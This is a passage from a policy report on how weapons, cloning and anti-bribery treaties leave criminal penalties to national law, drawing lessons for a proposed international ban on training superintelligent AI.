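Many governments do not finish this step. The OPCW, which oversees the Chemical Weapons Convention, counted national laws in July 2012, fifteen years after the treaty took effect. It found that 141 parties, three-quarters of the total, had reported on their legislation. Only 132 had penalties in place, 116 applied their law to conduct abroad, and 88 had laws covering all the key areas.

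A known suspect can escape punishment if national law has not yet made the act a crime. In May 2000 the ILOVEYOU computer virus spread from the Philippines to millions of computers, and investigators soon identified a suspect, Onel de Guzman. Philippine law did not yet make it a crime to write or release a virus. Prosecutors tried to use laws on theft and credit card fraud, then dropped the case. The Philippine Congress passed a suitable law within weeks, but the legality principle prevented prosecutors from applying it to what had happened before it passed.

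The exception for acts that were already crimes under international law is narrow. Murphy describes an Estonian case in which the European Court of Human Rights accepted convictions for crimes against humanity, even though the acts might have been lawful under Soviet law when the accused committed them. But in a 2015 case the court held that Lithuania had applied its genocide law retroactively to the killing of a political group, because the international definition of genocide had not included political groups at the time. A new offence of training an oversized AI system would have no history as an international crime.

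The statute also has to cover the whole offence. Under the official commentary on the OECD convention, a country may define the offence in its own words, provided that a conviction doesn't require proof of anything beyond the treaty's definition. Under a similar rule for AI, if the treaty banned all training above the limit, a country could not restrict its crime to engineers who intended to cause harm. That sort of restriction is easy to miss in a long statute, and it would make most prosecutions impossible.

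### Choosing the penalty

A legislature that dislikes the treaty can make the conduct a crime but set only a token fine. More often, penalties differ because countries have different sentencing habits, and the gaps are large even for the worst crimes. Murphy collected national penalties for crimes against humanity. Finland allows one year to life in prison, with a minimum of eight years for aggravated cases. Switzerland sets a minimum of five years. Spain punishes torture committed as a crime against humanity with four to eight years, or fifteen to twenty if the crime causes a death.

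None of these countries treats the crime as trivial, but someone convicted in Spain could be free before the earliest release date of someone convicted elsewhere. Under a ban on AI development, this would matter if laboratories compared prison terms when choosing where to work, though they would probably care more about the chance of prosecution than about the difference between five years and eight.

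Some legal systems don't recognise corporate crime. The OECD Anti-Bribery Convention lets those countries use non-criminal sanctions against companies, including monetary ones, as long as they are effective, proportionate and dissuasive. Governments must also be able to confiscate the bribe and the profits from it, or impose monetary sanctions of similar effect. The commentary lists further options, such as barring a company from public contracts or winding it up by court order. Winding up is close to the "corporate death penalty" in the Sanders bill.

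### Reaching conduct abroad

Malaysia could try the Danish engineer because the computers were there. If Malaysia had no statute, or didn't want to lose the data centre's business, Denmark would have to act. It could do so only if its law covered what Danes do abroad.

The Chemical Weapons Convention requires every party to apply its criminal law to banned acts its citizens commit abroad. The OECD's anti-bribery convention requires this only of countries that already prosecute their citizens for other offences committed abroad, and on the same principles. Common-law countries such as Britain have traditionally prosecuted their citizens for few crimes committed abroad. If an AI treaty copied the chemical weapons clause, ControlAI's British bill would not satisfy it unless Parliament extended the bill to British engineers who worked entirely overseas.

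A broad definition of territory can close part of the gap. The OECD commentary says that jurisdiction over acts on a country's territory should not require an extensive physical connection to the bribery. If an AI treaty took the same approach, the instructions that the engineer sent from a flat in Copenhagen to the Malaysian data centre might be enough to give Danish courts jurisdiction. Two countries could then claim the same case. When this happens under the OECD convention, the countries must consult, if one of them asks, on which is better placed to prosecute.

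### Investigating and deciding to prosecute

Danish police who want training logs from a building in Malaysia have to ask the Malaysian authorities, who may refuse if the act isn't a crime in Malaysia. This condition is called dual criminality. Under the OECD convention, a party that insists on dual criminality must treat it as met if the offence falls within the convention. No party may refuse help in a criminal case because of bank secrecy. The chemical weapons treaty has only a general duty to provide "the appropriate form of legal assistance", so a reluctant government has more ways to delay.

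The police can also run out of time, because many countries forbid prosecution after a fixed number of years and a company can hide foreign bribes for a long time. Article 6 of the OECD convention requires an "adequate" period for investigation and prosecution but does not specify its length.

Even with good evidence, a prosecutor may face pressure to drop a case. Article 5 of the OECD Anti-Bribery Convention forbids authorities to consider the national economic interest, relations with another state or the identity of the suspect. Under the OECD commentary, prosecutors may still choose which cases to bring, as they normally do, but they must choose for professional reasons, free of improper political influence.

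Article 5 did not prevent Britain from ending its most prominent foreign bribery investigation. In December 2006 the Serious Fraud Office dropped an inquiry into the arms company BAE Systems' dealings with Saudi Arabia, after the Saudi side threatened to stop cooperating against terrorism. The House of Lords ruled in 2008 that the office's director had acted lawfully because he was protecting British lives. Article 5 doesn't mention national security. A government that wanted to protect its leading AI laboratory would almost certainly cite national security too, and would find that easier to defend than an argument about jobs.

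### Extradite or prosecute

The engineer is now in Brazil, which had no part in the training run. An extradite-or-prosecute clause is meant to stop her from avoiding prosecution there. It requires Brazil either to send her to a country that will try her or to give the case to its own prosecutors. According to a comment published by the American Society of International Law, states have included this duty in every treaty since 1970 that addresses a specific form of terrorism.

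The wording determines when the duty begins. The International Law Commission's *Final report* (2014) compares the main versions. In the 1929 treaty on counterfeit money and its successors, a country has to prosecute only after it has refused another country's extradition request. Brazil could leave the engineer alone as long as no country requested her extradition. The 1949 Geneva Conventions require a country to bring suspects before its own courts as soon as it knows they are on its territory, even if no other country has asked for them, though it may hand them over instead. M. Cherif Bassiouni and Edward Wise, whose book the Commission cites, are among the scholars who stress that the requesting country must first show a prima facie case.

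Most later treaties copy the "Hague formula" from the hijacking convention. If a state finds a suspect on its territory and does not extradite him, it must submit the case to its prosecutors "without exception whatsoever". The formula leaves unclear whether this duty depends on an extradition request. In *Belgium v. Senegal* (2012), the International Court of Justice held that under the similar clause in the torture convention, the duty applies even without a request, though the state can release itself from the duty by extraditing the suspect. Prosecutors may still decide not to bring charges if the evidence is poor.

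The case concerned Hissène Habré, a former president of Chad accused of torture and mass killing, who had fled to Senegal in 1990. Senegal had ratified the torture convention in 1986 but had never given its courts power over torture that foreigners committed abroad, so when a judge in Dakar indicted Habré in 2000, an appeals court dismissed the case. Belgium asked for his extradition in 2005 and didn't get it. Senegal changed its law in 2007, but a West African regional court ruled in 2010 that trying him in an ordinary court under the new law would break the rule against retroactive punishment.

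After the judgment, Senegal and the African Union created a special court with Senegalese and foreign judges, which sentenced Habré to life in prison in 2016. So the clause worked, but only after sixteen years of litigation and because Belgium was willing to sue. The International Court accepted Belgium's claim because every party to the torture convention has a legal interest in the others' compliance. The International Law Commission thinks other treaties may create the same right to sue. Without that right, an AI treaty would depend on a country harmed by the violation to bring a case, and a training run that slightly increases everyone's risk may not have an obvious victim.

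Dual criminality can also block extradition. The Philippines had no law against computer viruses, and this protected de Guzman from an American trial as well, because its extradition treaty with the United States covered only acts that both countries punished. The OECD convention deals with this by making foreign bribery an extraditable offence in every party and treating the dual criminality condition as met. Countries that refuse to extradite their own citizens must submit the case to their prosecutors.

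Other obstacles include expired time limits, political asylum and a possible death sentence in the requesting country. Brazil has no duty to extradite or prosecute if it hasn't joined the treaty. The Commission left open whether that duty has become a general rule of international law for any crime. For AI development, the duty would have to come from the treaty text.

### Passing sentence and reporting it

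None of the clauses in the table requires a judge to impose a minimum sentence. A court can convict the engineer but suspend her prison term, or a president can pardon her afterwards. Trying her in an international court would not make sentences uniform either. Murphy notes that the tribunal for Rwanda applied a single statute but gave prison terms from six to forty-five years in genocide cases.

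Governments then have to report to the other parties, but these reports often describe their laws rather than how they enforce them. Parties to the Chemical Weapons Convention must inform the OPCW of their "legislative and administrative measures". According to the ICRC, a state must report under the Mine Ban Treaty within 180 days of joining and then by 30 April every year. A country with a strong statute and no prosecutions could satisfy the duty to report its laws.

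The OECD convention provides for closer checks. Each government answers a questionnaire about its own performance, and a working group of the other parties then reviews that government's record. This peer review can cover enforcement as well as legislation, so a country that never prosecutes anyone may have to explain why.

### Why drafters leave the penalty open

The simplest reason is that countries disagree about what counts as a heavy sentence. In the early 1970s the International Law Commission drafted a treaty to protect diplomats that called for "severe penalties". States changed this to "appropriate penalties". Murphy reports one complaint that the original wording implied a heavier punishment merely because the victim was a diplomat.

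States had the same argument again when they negotiated the 1979 treaty against hostage-taking. Mexico, the Netherlands and Denmark pointed out that there was no shared understanding of "severe". Mexico, Iran, Chile and Nicaragua preferred "appropriate" because they thought it would better guarantee legal fairness, and states worried that tougher language might encourage human rights violations. They settled on penalties that reflect the "grave nature" of the offence, a phrase that has since become standard.

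The death penalty makes agreement on punishment even harder. Many governments consider executions a human rights violation, but a substantial minority, including the United States and China, still allow them. A treaty that fixed the punishment would have to either permit the death penalty or rule it out. Leaving the punishment to national law lets both groups join, and an AI treaty would be of limited use if either the United States or China stayed out.

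Governments also regard punishment as part of their sovereignty. During talks on a treaty against enforced disappearances, several delegations welcomed the "room for manoeuvre" that the penalty clause gave them. At a more recent United Nations debate on crimes against humanity, one delegation argued that states are primarily responsible for punishing these crimes and that national criminal laws were a "logical and inevitable consequence" of this.

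Leaving penalties to national law should also make ratification easier and quicker, because a legislature can add one offence to its existing code without rewriting the rules on sentencing or corporate guilt. The commentary on the OECD convention describes the convention's aim as "functional equivalence", meaning that each country must be able to punish foreign bribery effectively but need not change the basic principles of its legal system. Even so, the 2012 chemical weapons figures show that many governments ratified the treaty without finishing the legislation.

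### Can anyone police a vague standard?

The lawyer Joseph Lambert, whom Murphy quotes, saw "intended obscurity" in the wording of the hostage treaty. He saw a case for a uniform range of penalties, which would make sentences consistent and ensure that offenders received some punishment, but he doubted that states would accept one. The objection to delegation is therefore that if governments chose "appropriate" because it commits them to so little, other governments will struggle to prove that anyone has violated it.

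This is less of a problem at the extremes. Murphy concludes that the "grave nature" wording calls for penalties like those a country uses for its serious crimes, so a small fine for torture would plainly fail. Someone has to decide each case in between, and under the torture convention a committee of independent experts does.

In *Guridi v. Spain* (2005), the committee considered the case of three Spanish civil guards convicted of torturing a detainee. The trial court had given them prison sentences of more than four years. Spain's Supreme Court cut these to one year, and the government then pardoned the men. The committee found the lighter penalties and the pardons incompatible with Spain's duty to impose appropriate punishment, even though the treaty doesn't specify a sentence length. But it had no power to reverse the pardons, which had been granted six years before its decision.

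The reply to the objection therefore depends on having a body that can examine cases. The Genocide Convention has no such expert committee, so its "effective penalties" have received much less detailed scrutiny. The International Law Commission also left a monitoring body out of its draft treaty on crimes against humanity. A compilation by the American Branch of the International Law Association (ABILA 2026) includes proposals from states and civil society groups to add one.

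## Weapons and cloning bans that left penalties to states

The OPCW reports every year on the laws that parties to the Chemical Weapons Convention have passed to implement it. These reports are probably the fullest record of what governments do when a treaty leaves penalties to them, but they cover only the laws. Nobody keeps a comparable count of prosecutions, and there is no way to count the weapons that fear of prison has stopped chemists from making. The records for the bans on biological weapons, landmines and human cloning have the same gaps.

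### Chemical weapons

By 31 July 2025, 28 years after the convention entered into force, 166 of its 193 parties had reported implementing legislation, according to the OPCW's *Overview of the Status of Implementation of Article VII* (2025). In 130 of them, the law covered all the "initial measures", the OPCW's term for the minimum that even a country without a declarable chemical plant needs. These include a ban on the acts the treaty forbids, penalties for them, and the power to punish citizens who commit them abroad. The other 36 had incomplete laws, and the remaining 27 parties had no law or had not reported one.

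The OPCW's members tried to speed this up early on. Their *Plan of Action Regarding the Implementation of Article VII Obligations* (2003) set a deadline of November 2005 for the missing laws, "including penal legislation". Governments that needed help with drafting were supposed to say so by March 2004, and the OPCW's staff and other members would then provide it. The staff also had to report regularly on progress. Members agreed to review the position in 2005 and consider "any appropriate measures" to ensure compliance, but the plan did not suggest a prison term or threaten a particular sanction.

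When the deadline arrived, the members adopted the OPCW's *Follow-up to the Plan of Action* (2005), which reaffirmed the duty to legislate. In the 2012 count, fewer than half of the members had laws covering all the key areas. The members suspended some of Syria's rights in 2021, as the Syrian Network for Human Rights describes, but they have never suspended a country's rights merely because it lacked a criminal law.

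The OPCW changed its criteria in 2013, so the table starts there. The middle row comes from an earlier report, OPCW (2021).

| Year | Parties with legislation | Laws covering all initial measures | No legislation reported |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2013 | 142 | 107 | 47 |
| 2021 | 158 | 118 | 35 |
| 2025 | 166 | 130 | 27 |

The number of complete laws grew by 23 in twelve years, or about two a year. At that pace, the remaining 63 parties would need about thirty more years. For an AI treaty, the total would matter less than which countries lacked a law. Most countries have no data centre that could train a frontier model, but a company that wanted to build one could choose a country without a law.

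These figures are also less reliable than they seem, because governments report on themselves. If a government doesn't answer the annual questionnaire, the OPCW generally leaves its earlier status unchanged. Only nine of the 27 countries without a reported law replied in 2025. Twenty-five of the 27 have told the OPCW that they were working on a draft, but some governments admit that their drafts have been stuck for years. Others say they don't have a full overview of their own relevant laws.

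Keeping a law up to date is even harder. In 2019 the parties added the Novichok nerve agents to Schedule 1, the treaty's list of the most tightly controlled chemicals, and the change bound every party from June 2020. Five years later, the OPCW could confirm that the change had taken effect in the national law of only 82 parties, or 43%. Some of these countries did not have to act, because their statutes refer directly to the treaty's list and so update automatically.

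An AI treaty would probably have to revise its limits more often than that, as programmers find ways to train stronger systems with less computing power. Any national statute that simply copied the treaty's original figure would soon be out of date.

The chemical treaty has some protection against this problem, because it bans any toxic chemical that someone intends to use as a weapon, whether or not it is on a list. Britain's Chemical Weapons Act 1996 contains the same general ban. After a Novichok attack in Salisbury in March 2018 nearly killed a former Russian spy, Sergei Skripal, and his daughter, British prosecutors charged two Russian men with several crimes, including using and possessing Novichok in breach of the Act.

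The suspects have never stood trial. Russia's constitution forbids it to extradite its citizens, and the Chemical Weapons Convention has no extradite-or-prosecute clause. Russia would have to arrest the men itself, but Britain says they worked for Russian military intelligence and accuses the Russian government of sending them. Inspections had not removed the danger either, as the attack came only six months after the OPCW confirmed the destruction of Russia's declared stockpile.

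### What Japanese law did not forbid

Japan signed the Chemical Weapons Convention in January 1993 but had not yet passed a law to carry it out when a religious cult, Aum Shinrikyo, began making the nerve agent sarin later that year. The cult built a production plant in a village near Mount Fuji. Its members released sarin in the city of Matsumoto in June 1994, killing eight people, and on the Tokyo subway on 20 March 1995, killing more than a dozen and injuring thousands.

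When police found sarin residue in soil near the cult's buildings in late 1994, making or possessing sarin was not in itself a crime under Japanese law. To treat the production as a crime, they would have had to show that the makers intended to kill someone. The obvious charge was preparing for murder, which carried a maximum of two years in prison. Prosecutors later used that charge against cult members who had worked on the sarin plant.

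Japan enacted two laws within five weeks of the subway attack. One prepared the country to join the chemical weapons treaty. The other set maximum sentences of seven years for making or possessing sarin and similar poisons, ten years if the person intended to release them, and life for a release that endangered the public. Prosecutors could not apply either law to what the cult had already done. Courts convicted its leading members mainly of murder, and Japan executed thirteen of them in 2018.

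An earlier law might have prevented the subway attack, since police could have sought a warrant based on the soil samples alone. But they had other reasons for moving slowly, including caution about investigating a registered religious organisation. The cult was also working on biological weapons, which Japan had outlawed in 1982 to carry out the Biological Weapons Convention. That ban did not deter the cult, because its members were prepared to kill and the police weren't watching them. In 1993 cult members sprayed anthrax from a Tokyo rooftop. The strain was harmless, and police did not learn of the spraying until after the subway attack.

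The Japanese case is a good argument for making it a crime to build a banned AI system. If the law punished only the harm a system caused, police who discovered a forbidden training run would be in much the same position as the Japanese police in 1994.

### A chemical weapons law used against a jealous wife

The American law of 1998 had the opposite defect. It copied the treaty's definition, under which almost any toxic chemical counts as a chemical weapon unless someone has it for a peaceful purpose. This breadth makes sense in a treaty, because it prevents a government from evading the ban by inventing a new poison, but in a criminal statute it also covers a great deal of ordinary crime.

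Carol Anne Bond, a microbiologist in Pennsylvania, discovered that her husband had fathered a child with her close friend Myrlinda Haynes. Over several months in 2006 and 2007, Bond went to Haynes's home at least 24 times and spread two toxic chemicals on her car door, letterbox and doorknob. She had stolen one chemical from her employer and bought the other online. Haynes usually noticed the chemicals and suffered only a minor burn on her thumb. The local police did little. Federal postal inspectors then filmed Bond at the house, and federal prosecutors charged her with possessing and using a chemical weapon. She received six years in prison.

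In *Bond v. United States* (2014), all nine Supreme Court justices voted to overturn the conviction, but for different reasons. Chief Justice John Roberts, writing for six of them, held that Congress had not clearly intended the statute to cover local crimes that individual states normally prosecute. He noted that, read literally, it would apply to a parent who considered poisoning the children's goldfish with vinegar. Justice Antonin Scalia replied that the statute plainly covered what Bond had done. He would have held it unconstitutional in her case because he thought Congress could not use a treaty to take over powers that the Constitution leaves to the states, a question the majority avoided.

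The decision weakened the law only to a limited extent. In 2015 a federal appeals court upheld a man's conviction under the same statute for releasing a cloud of chlorine gas in an Arizona neighbourhood, which forced people to evacuate.

An AI statute could run into the same problem if it copied a treaty's broad definition of dangerous AI. A ban on systems that someone could "easily modify" into superintelligence, as in the early version of the Sanders bill, might cover a student adapting a free model at home. A training-compute threshold avoids this, because no student can afford to exceed it. Scalia's objection should also carry less weight for AI, because large training runs depend on buying or renting thousands of chips, and Congress can regulate that commerce without a treaty.

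### Biological weapons and the Soviet programme

The Biological Weapons Convention has about 190 parties but no inspectors, only a small support unit in Geneva. It also has no official yearly count of national criminal laws like the OPCW's. *Recent Developments in the National Implementation of Biological Weapons Convention*, by the legal scholar de Vries (2023), examined national legislation and found a clear increase in criminal laws on biological weapons over the previous 18 years.

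The closest thing to a global count comes from a United Nations committee that records measures against nuclear, chemical and biological weapons. The BWC Implementation Support Unit (2022) noted that the committee had recorded 50% of the possible measures for biological weapons, compared with 58% for chemical and 61% for nuclear weapons. These measures go well beyond criminal law, so the 50% figure does not mean that half of all countries can imprison someone for making a biological weapon.

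In 1991 the parties agreed to tell each other about their legislation and their past weapons programmes. The Arms Control Association's *The Biological Weapons Convention (BWC) At A Glance* calls these and the convention's other voluntary declarations "largely unsuccessful", because the vast majority of parties have consistently failed to submit them. Participation has improved in recent years, but even declarations submitted on time are weak evidence, because nobody can check them.

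The worst known breach of the convention was by the Soviet Union, one of its sponsors. By the time the Soviet Union ratified in 1975, its leaders had set up Biopreparat, a supposedly civilian organisation that secretly developed weapons from anthrax, plague and smallpox and came to employ tens of thousands of people. In April 1979, anthrax leaked from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed the deaths on contaminated meat.

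The United States suspected the truth but could not demand an inspection. Under the convention it could complain to the Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto. The outside world learned the scale of the programme mainly from scientists who defected, the first in 1989. Russia's president, Boris Yeltsin, admitted in 1992 that the military had caused the Sverdlovsk deaths. Two years later, the American biologist Matthew Meselson and colleagues showed that most of the victims had lived or worked in a narrow strip downwind of the plant.

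No prison term in Soviet law would have affected a programme that the state itself ran. Inspectors might have, because they could at least have asked to see the plant at Sverdlovsk while the evidence was fresh. But biological research is hard to inspect, since the same fermenters can produce vaccines or weapons. The Salisbury attack also shows that a country can keep an undeclared poison even under a treaty with inspectors.

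Governments spent six years negotiating an inspection system for biological weapons. In 2001 the United States rejected the draft, arguing that it would not catch cheats and would expose the secrets of American companies and defence laboratories. AI companies would probably raise the second objection too, since inspectors checking a training run might learn how a company designed its model.

### An order from the Security Council

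In April 2004 the Security Council adopted Resolution 1540 to get national laws in place faster than by waiting for states to ratify treaties. The resolution binds all UN member states to keep nuclear, chemical and biological weapons from non-state actors, as the Nautilus Institute's *The UN Security Council Resolution 1540* explains. Each country must pass and enforce "appropriate effective laws" against making, acquiring or using these weapons, even if it has never joined the treaties that ban them. The resolution leaves the penalties to each country, and the committee that oversees it has no power to punish governments that do nothing.

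The resolution probably led to new laws, though how many is hard to say. The increase that de Vries found coincides with it. The growth in chemical weapons laws is weaker evidence, because the OPCW's plan of action began only six months before the resolution and either could explain that growth. Governments were also passing many terrorism laws in those years, partly because of a separate Security Council resolution after the attacks of 11 September 2001.

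Many of the new laws are narrower than the biological weapons treaty. De Vries distinguishes laws that ban biological weapons generally from laws that ban them only in connection with terrorism. Under the second type, a scientist who made a biological weapon for a paying customer, with no terrorist purpose, might commit no offence. A similar AI law would miss nearly everyone who might build ASI, since they would do so for profit or out of scientific ambition.

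In a November 2025 statement published by the United Nations, the committee's chair reported significant progress but called full implementation a long-term task, even after more than twenty years of work. According to UNODA's *1540er* (2026), the committee took part in 26 outreach events between August 2025 and March 2026 and published its first voluntary guide to national export controls. Its next full review is due in 2027.

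The Security Council could in principle issue a similar order on AI, which would bind every country at once. Any permanent member could veto it, and some governments would object to fifteen states making law for everyone else. Pakistan raised this objection in 2004, although it then voted for the resolution.

Copying the text of Resolution 1540 into an AI treaty could also leave a gap. The resolution defines a non-state actor as a person or body not acting under the lawful authority of any state. A company building superintelligence under a government contract might fall outside that definition, but an AI ban would need to cover such projects.

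### Landmines

The Mine Ban Treaty has a similar record on legislation to the chemical weapons treaty. Two decades after the mine ban took effect in 1999, dozens of parties had neither passed a law to enforce it nor told the others that their existing laws were enough. Known prosecutions are rare.

A national law may achieve little when the country's own army breaks it. Yemen outlawed antipersonnel mines in 2005, but during an uprising in 2011, soldiers of its Republican Guard laid thousands of them near the capital, Sanaa. In 2013 the government admitted that this had violated the Mine Ban Treaty and promised that military prosecutors would investigate. No conviction is publicly known.

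The parties have nevertheless destroyed more than 55 million stockpiled mines. The treaty required governments to do this themselves, so it is evidence that states kept their promises, not that the threat of prison deterred soldiers. States can also leave the treaty, as Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Finland and Poland did between December 2025 and February 2026 because they feared a Russian attack. Once a country has left, its legislature can repeal the national offence too.

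### Human cloning

Human reproductive cloning is the closest precedent for banning a line of research. It was banned before anyone had cloned a person, and the ban applies mainly to scientists and doctors rather than to armies. In January 1998, less than a year after scientists in Scotland announced the birth of Dolly the cloned sheep, the Council of Europe opened for signature a protocol that prohibits creating a human being genetically identical to another, living or dead. The protocol supplements the Council's 1997 convention on biomedicine, which requires each state to provide "appropriate sanctions". The protocol took effect in 2001, and roughly half of the Council's members have ratified it.

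National penalties for reproductive cloning vary widely. France, which signed the protocol on the first day, classes such cloning as a crime against the human species and punishes it with up to 30 years in prison and a €7.5 million fine, while the maximum prison sentence in Germany is five years.

| Country | Maximum prison term for reproductive cloning | Position on the protocol |
|---|---|---|
| France | 30 years; life for an organised group | Signed |
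| Australia | 15 years | Outside |
| United Kingdom | 10 years | Outside |
| Japan | 10 years | Outside |
| China | 7 years | Outside |
| Germany | 5 years | Outside |
| Spain | 5 years | Party |
| United States | No specific federal crime | Outside |

The protocol had little to do with these laws. Germany banned cloning by statute in 1990, years before the protocol existed, and most of the other countries in the table never joined. Germany stayed out of the biomedicine convention because many Germans thought it protected patients too weakly, while Britain stayed out because it wanted more freedom for embryo research. Only countries in the convention can join the protocol, so both remained outside a cloning ban they agreed with. An AI treaty could lose countries in the same way if its drafters attached it to a wider agreement on AI.

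Britain's 1990 law on embryo research defined an embryo in terms of fertilisation, but cloning replaces the nucleus of an egg and involves no fertilisation. In November 2001 the High Court ruled that the law did not cover cloned embryos, and Parliament passed a specific ban within three weeks. Higher courts later decided that the old law had covered cloned embryos after all, but a scientist could have used the gap in the meantime. A legal definition of AI training could likewise fail to cover a new method that its drafters had not imagined.

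In 2001, France and Germany proposed a worldwide treaty at the United Nations to ban cloning babies. Almost every government opposed this kind of cloning, but the talks collapsed over whether to also ban cloning embryos for medical research, as the United States wanted. In 2005 the General Assembly adopted a non-binding declaration instead, by 84 votes to 34. Because governments could not agree on which research to prohibit, they never seriously debated penalties.

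No scientist has produced evidence of a cloned human birth. A company linked to the Raëlians, a religious movement, announced one in December 2002 but never let anyone test the child. Prosecutors therefore seem to have had nobody to charge with the main crime. It's hard to know how much the bans contributed to this, because there are other obstacles to human cloning. Cloning primates is difficult, and Chinese scientists didn't clone monkeys by the method used for Dolly the sheep until 2018, after many failed pregnancies. Few people want a cloned child, and a doctor who produced a deformed baby would be ruined even if she avoided prison. The United States has no specific federal crime of reproductive cloning, though some states ban it, and no clone has appeared there either.

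The case of He Jiankui suggests that as a technique becomes easier, someone may use it before national law sets a specific penalty. In 2018 the Chinese scientist announced the birth of twins whose genes he had edited as embryos, although Chinese guidelines prohibited this and most of his profession opposed it. China had no specific crime of implanting an edited embryo, so a court in Shenzhen convicted him of practising medicine illegally and sentenced him to three years in prison. In 2021 China made it a crime to implant edited or cloned human embryos, with a maximum sentence of seven years.

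He wanted scientific fame and needed only a small team and a willing clinic. A company building ASI would need far more people and equipment, which would make it easier to detect, but it would also expect enormous profits. Nobody has had a comparable financial reason to clone a human, so the absence of clones is weak evidence that a ban with similar penalties would stop an AI company.

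## Bribery and wildlife treaties that check national penalties

Companies have a strong financial reason to bribe foreign officials, and their own governments have a reason not to prosecute them, because foreign contracts bring in jobs and taxes. A government would face a similar temptation to spare its leading laboratory under an AI ban. The OECD Anti-Bribery Convention leaves penalties to national law, within the general standards in Article 3, but its parties review each other's laws and prosecutions and publish the results.

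The convention was a response to this temptation. The United States outlawed foreign bribery in 1977 with the Foreign Corrupt Practices Act (FCPA), and for twenty years it was the only country policing its own companies abroad. Germany even let companies deduct foreign bribes from their taxes. The US government pressed for a treaty so that honest American companies would stop losing contracts, as Bonucci and Daniel recount in *Designing Phase 5 of the OECD anti-bribery monitoring cycle* (2026). Nicola Bonucci is a former OECD director for legal affairs.

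### How the reviews work

Officials from all 46 parties meet in Paris several times a year as the Working Group on Bribery. They review each country in phases, years apart, and each phase is more demanding than the last.

| Phase | Began | Main question |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1999 | Does the country's statute meet the convention's requirements? |
| 2 | 2001 | Can its police, prosecutors and courts apply the statute in practice? |
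| 3 | 2010 | Is the country enforcing the law, and has it fixed earlier faults? |
| 4 | 2016 | What are this country's particular weaknesses in detection, enforcement and corporate liability? |
| 5 | In design | Not yet settled |

From Phase 2 onwards, a review starts with a questionnaire to the government. Examiners from two other countries then visit with OECD staff and question prosecutors, judges and ministry officials. They also meet companies, academics and campaigners, who may be more willing to say that a case has stalled. The team drafts a report with recommendations, and the Working Group debates it.

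The group adopts the report by "consensus minus one", so the country under review can argue against the findings but can't veto them, according to the OECD's *Working Group on Bribery* page. The OECD publishes the report, and the government has to report back on what it has changed, usually within two years.

If the government does little, the group can issue a critical press release or send a mission to its ministers. The OECD's *Public Summary Record* (2025) shows how persistent the group is. At one four-day meeting, it agreed to write to the Norwegian and Spanish justice ministers about slow reforms, rejected Poland's plan for fixing its faults as insufficient, and decided to invite the Danish ambassador to its next meeting because Denmark's reports were late.

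The reviews can also cover the size of penalties. Swiss law caps the fine for a company convicted of foreign bribery at five million francs, which is trivial for a large commodity trader. In 2025 the group sent a mission to Bern, and the OECD's *Switzerland should promptly adopt legislative reforms to protect private sector whistleblowers* (2025) called for higher fines. Swiss prosecutors can also confiscate a company's illegal profits, so the total it pays can exceed the cap. In 2019 they ordered the oil trader Gunvor to pay almost 94 million francs, of which 4 million was the fine.

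The group can keep saying publicly that a fine of five million francs is not "dissuasive", but it cannot raise the fine, and a country can lower its penalties. Belga's *OECD* reports that Belgium's new penal code reduced penalties for companies, although no Belgian company had been sanctioned for foreign bribery since 2013.

### How often governments punish anyone

By the end of 2024, the parties had convicted or sanctioned at least 752 people and 315 companies for foreign bribery in criminal proceedings, according to the OECD's *5 key data insights* (2026). They had imposed another 201 sanctions through civil or administrative proceedings. The chemical weapons and cloning bans have no similar record of enforcement. Still, across 46 parties and almost 26 years, 752 people is an average of less than one per country per year.

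Enforcement is also very uneven. Sixteen parties, about a third of the total, had never reported a sanction of any kind. Some of them are small economies with few companies working in corrupt markets, but Mexico is a major exporter and had no foreign bribery investigations under way in March 2025.

Governments punished about 30 people a year for bribery up to 2021, but only about 22 a year from 2022 to 2024. Most of the recent growth in enforcement has come from cases against companies, and the OECD thinks this reflects wider use of settlements. In a typical settlement, a deferred prosecution agreement, the company pays a penalty and improves its controls, and prosecutors drop the charge after a few years if it keeps to the terms. This avoids a long trial, but it also means that a company can admit to serious bribery without being convicted.

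The anti-corruption group Transparency International grades countries on their investigations, charges and sanctions, relative to their share of world exports. Its most recent grades, in *Exporting Corruption 2022*, covered 47 countries and territories, including a few large exporters outside the convention, such as China. Only the United States and Switzerland were rated "active" enforcers. Seven countries were "moderate", including the United Kingdom and Israel, which had both dropped from the top grade. The other 38 had limited enforcement or practically none.

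Active enforcers accounted for more than 20% of world exports every year from 2009 until their share began to fall in 2020. By 2022 it was only a little over half that. So enforcement was weakening well before the United States changed its policy in 2025.

### Does the convention reduce bribery?

Prosecutions are a poor measure of bribery, because a country with few cases might have honest companies or police who rarely investigate. Surveys are flawed too, because managers seldom admit to a crime.

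The political scientists Nathan Jensen and Edmund Malesky surveyed foreign companies in Vietnam about bribery without asking managers to confess to it. Each manager saw a list of things a company might do to get a permit, and a randomly chosen half of the managers saw one extra item, paying a bribe. The managers said only how many items applied to their company, so nobody could tell which ones. If the average was 0.2 higher among managers who saw the extra item, for example, about 20% of the companies had probably bribed.

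Jensen and Malesky then found that as the Phase 3 reviews began, bribery by companies from convention countries fell relative to bribery by companies from elsewhere. They attributed this to the reviews rather than to signing the convention, since most of these countries had signed it a decade earlier.

This result calls for caution because the study covers only one host country and may overstate the fall in total bribery. In 2021 the same two researchers, with Terrence Chapman and Scott Wolford, found signs that companies from outside the convention may have bribed more as their competitors became more careful. If so, that increase accounts for part of the gap. An AI ban that important countries haven't joined could have a similar side effect if laboratories there sped up once their rivals stopped.

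Other research examines whether enforcement reduces a country's trade, since the fear of losing trade is the main reason to spare one's own companies. Basarik Kasap's *Economic Analysis of OECD Anti-bribery Convention* separates countries that enforce the convention from those that only ratified it, and challenges the common view that the convention harms exports to corrupt markets. The study measures exports, so it can't show whether companies paid fewer bribes.

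### Britain and the Saudi arms contracts

Britain's abandoned investigation of BAE Systems was the first serious test of what the other parties could do when a large country protected an important company. Since 2004, the Serious Fraud Office (SFO) had been investigating payments connected with Al-Yamamah, a series of arms deals with Saudi Arabia worth tens of billions of pounds. BAE denied bribing anyone. In 2006, while investigators were trying to get records of Swiss bank accounts, the Saudi side made the threat over counter-terrorism that led the SFO's director to end the investigation.

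Two campaign groups, Corner House Research and the Campaign Against Arms Trade, took the director to court. In April 2008 the High Court ruled in their favour. It held that he had given in to a threat without showing that he had done all he could to resist it, and that this was incompatible with the rule of law. The House of Lords unanimously reversed the decision in July.

The Lords didn't decide whether dropping the case had violated Article 5, the convention's ban on economic and diplomatic motives. They didn't need to interpret it, because the director had said that he believed he was complying with it but would have stopped the inquiry even if he wasn't. Parliament had also never made the convention part of British law. The campaigners lost, and no court had decided whether a government may set Article 5 aside for national security.

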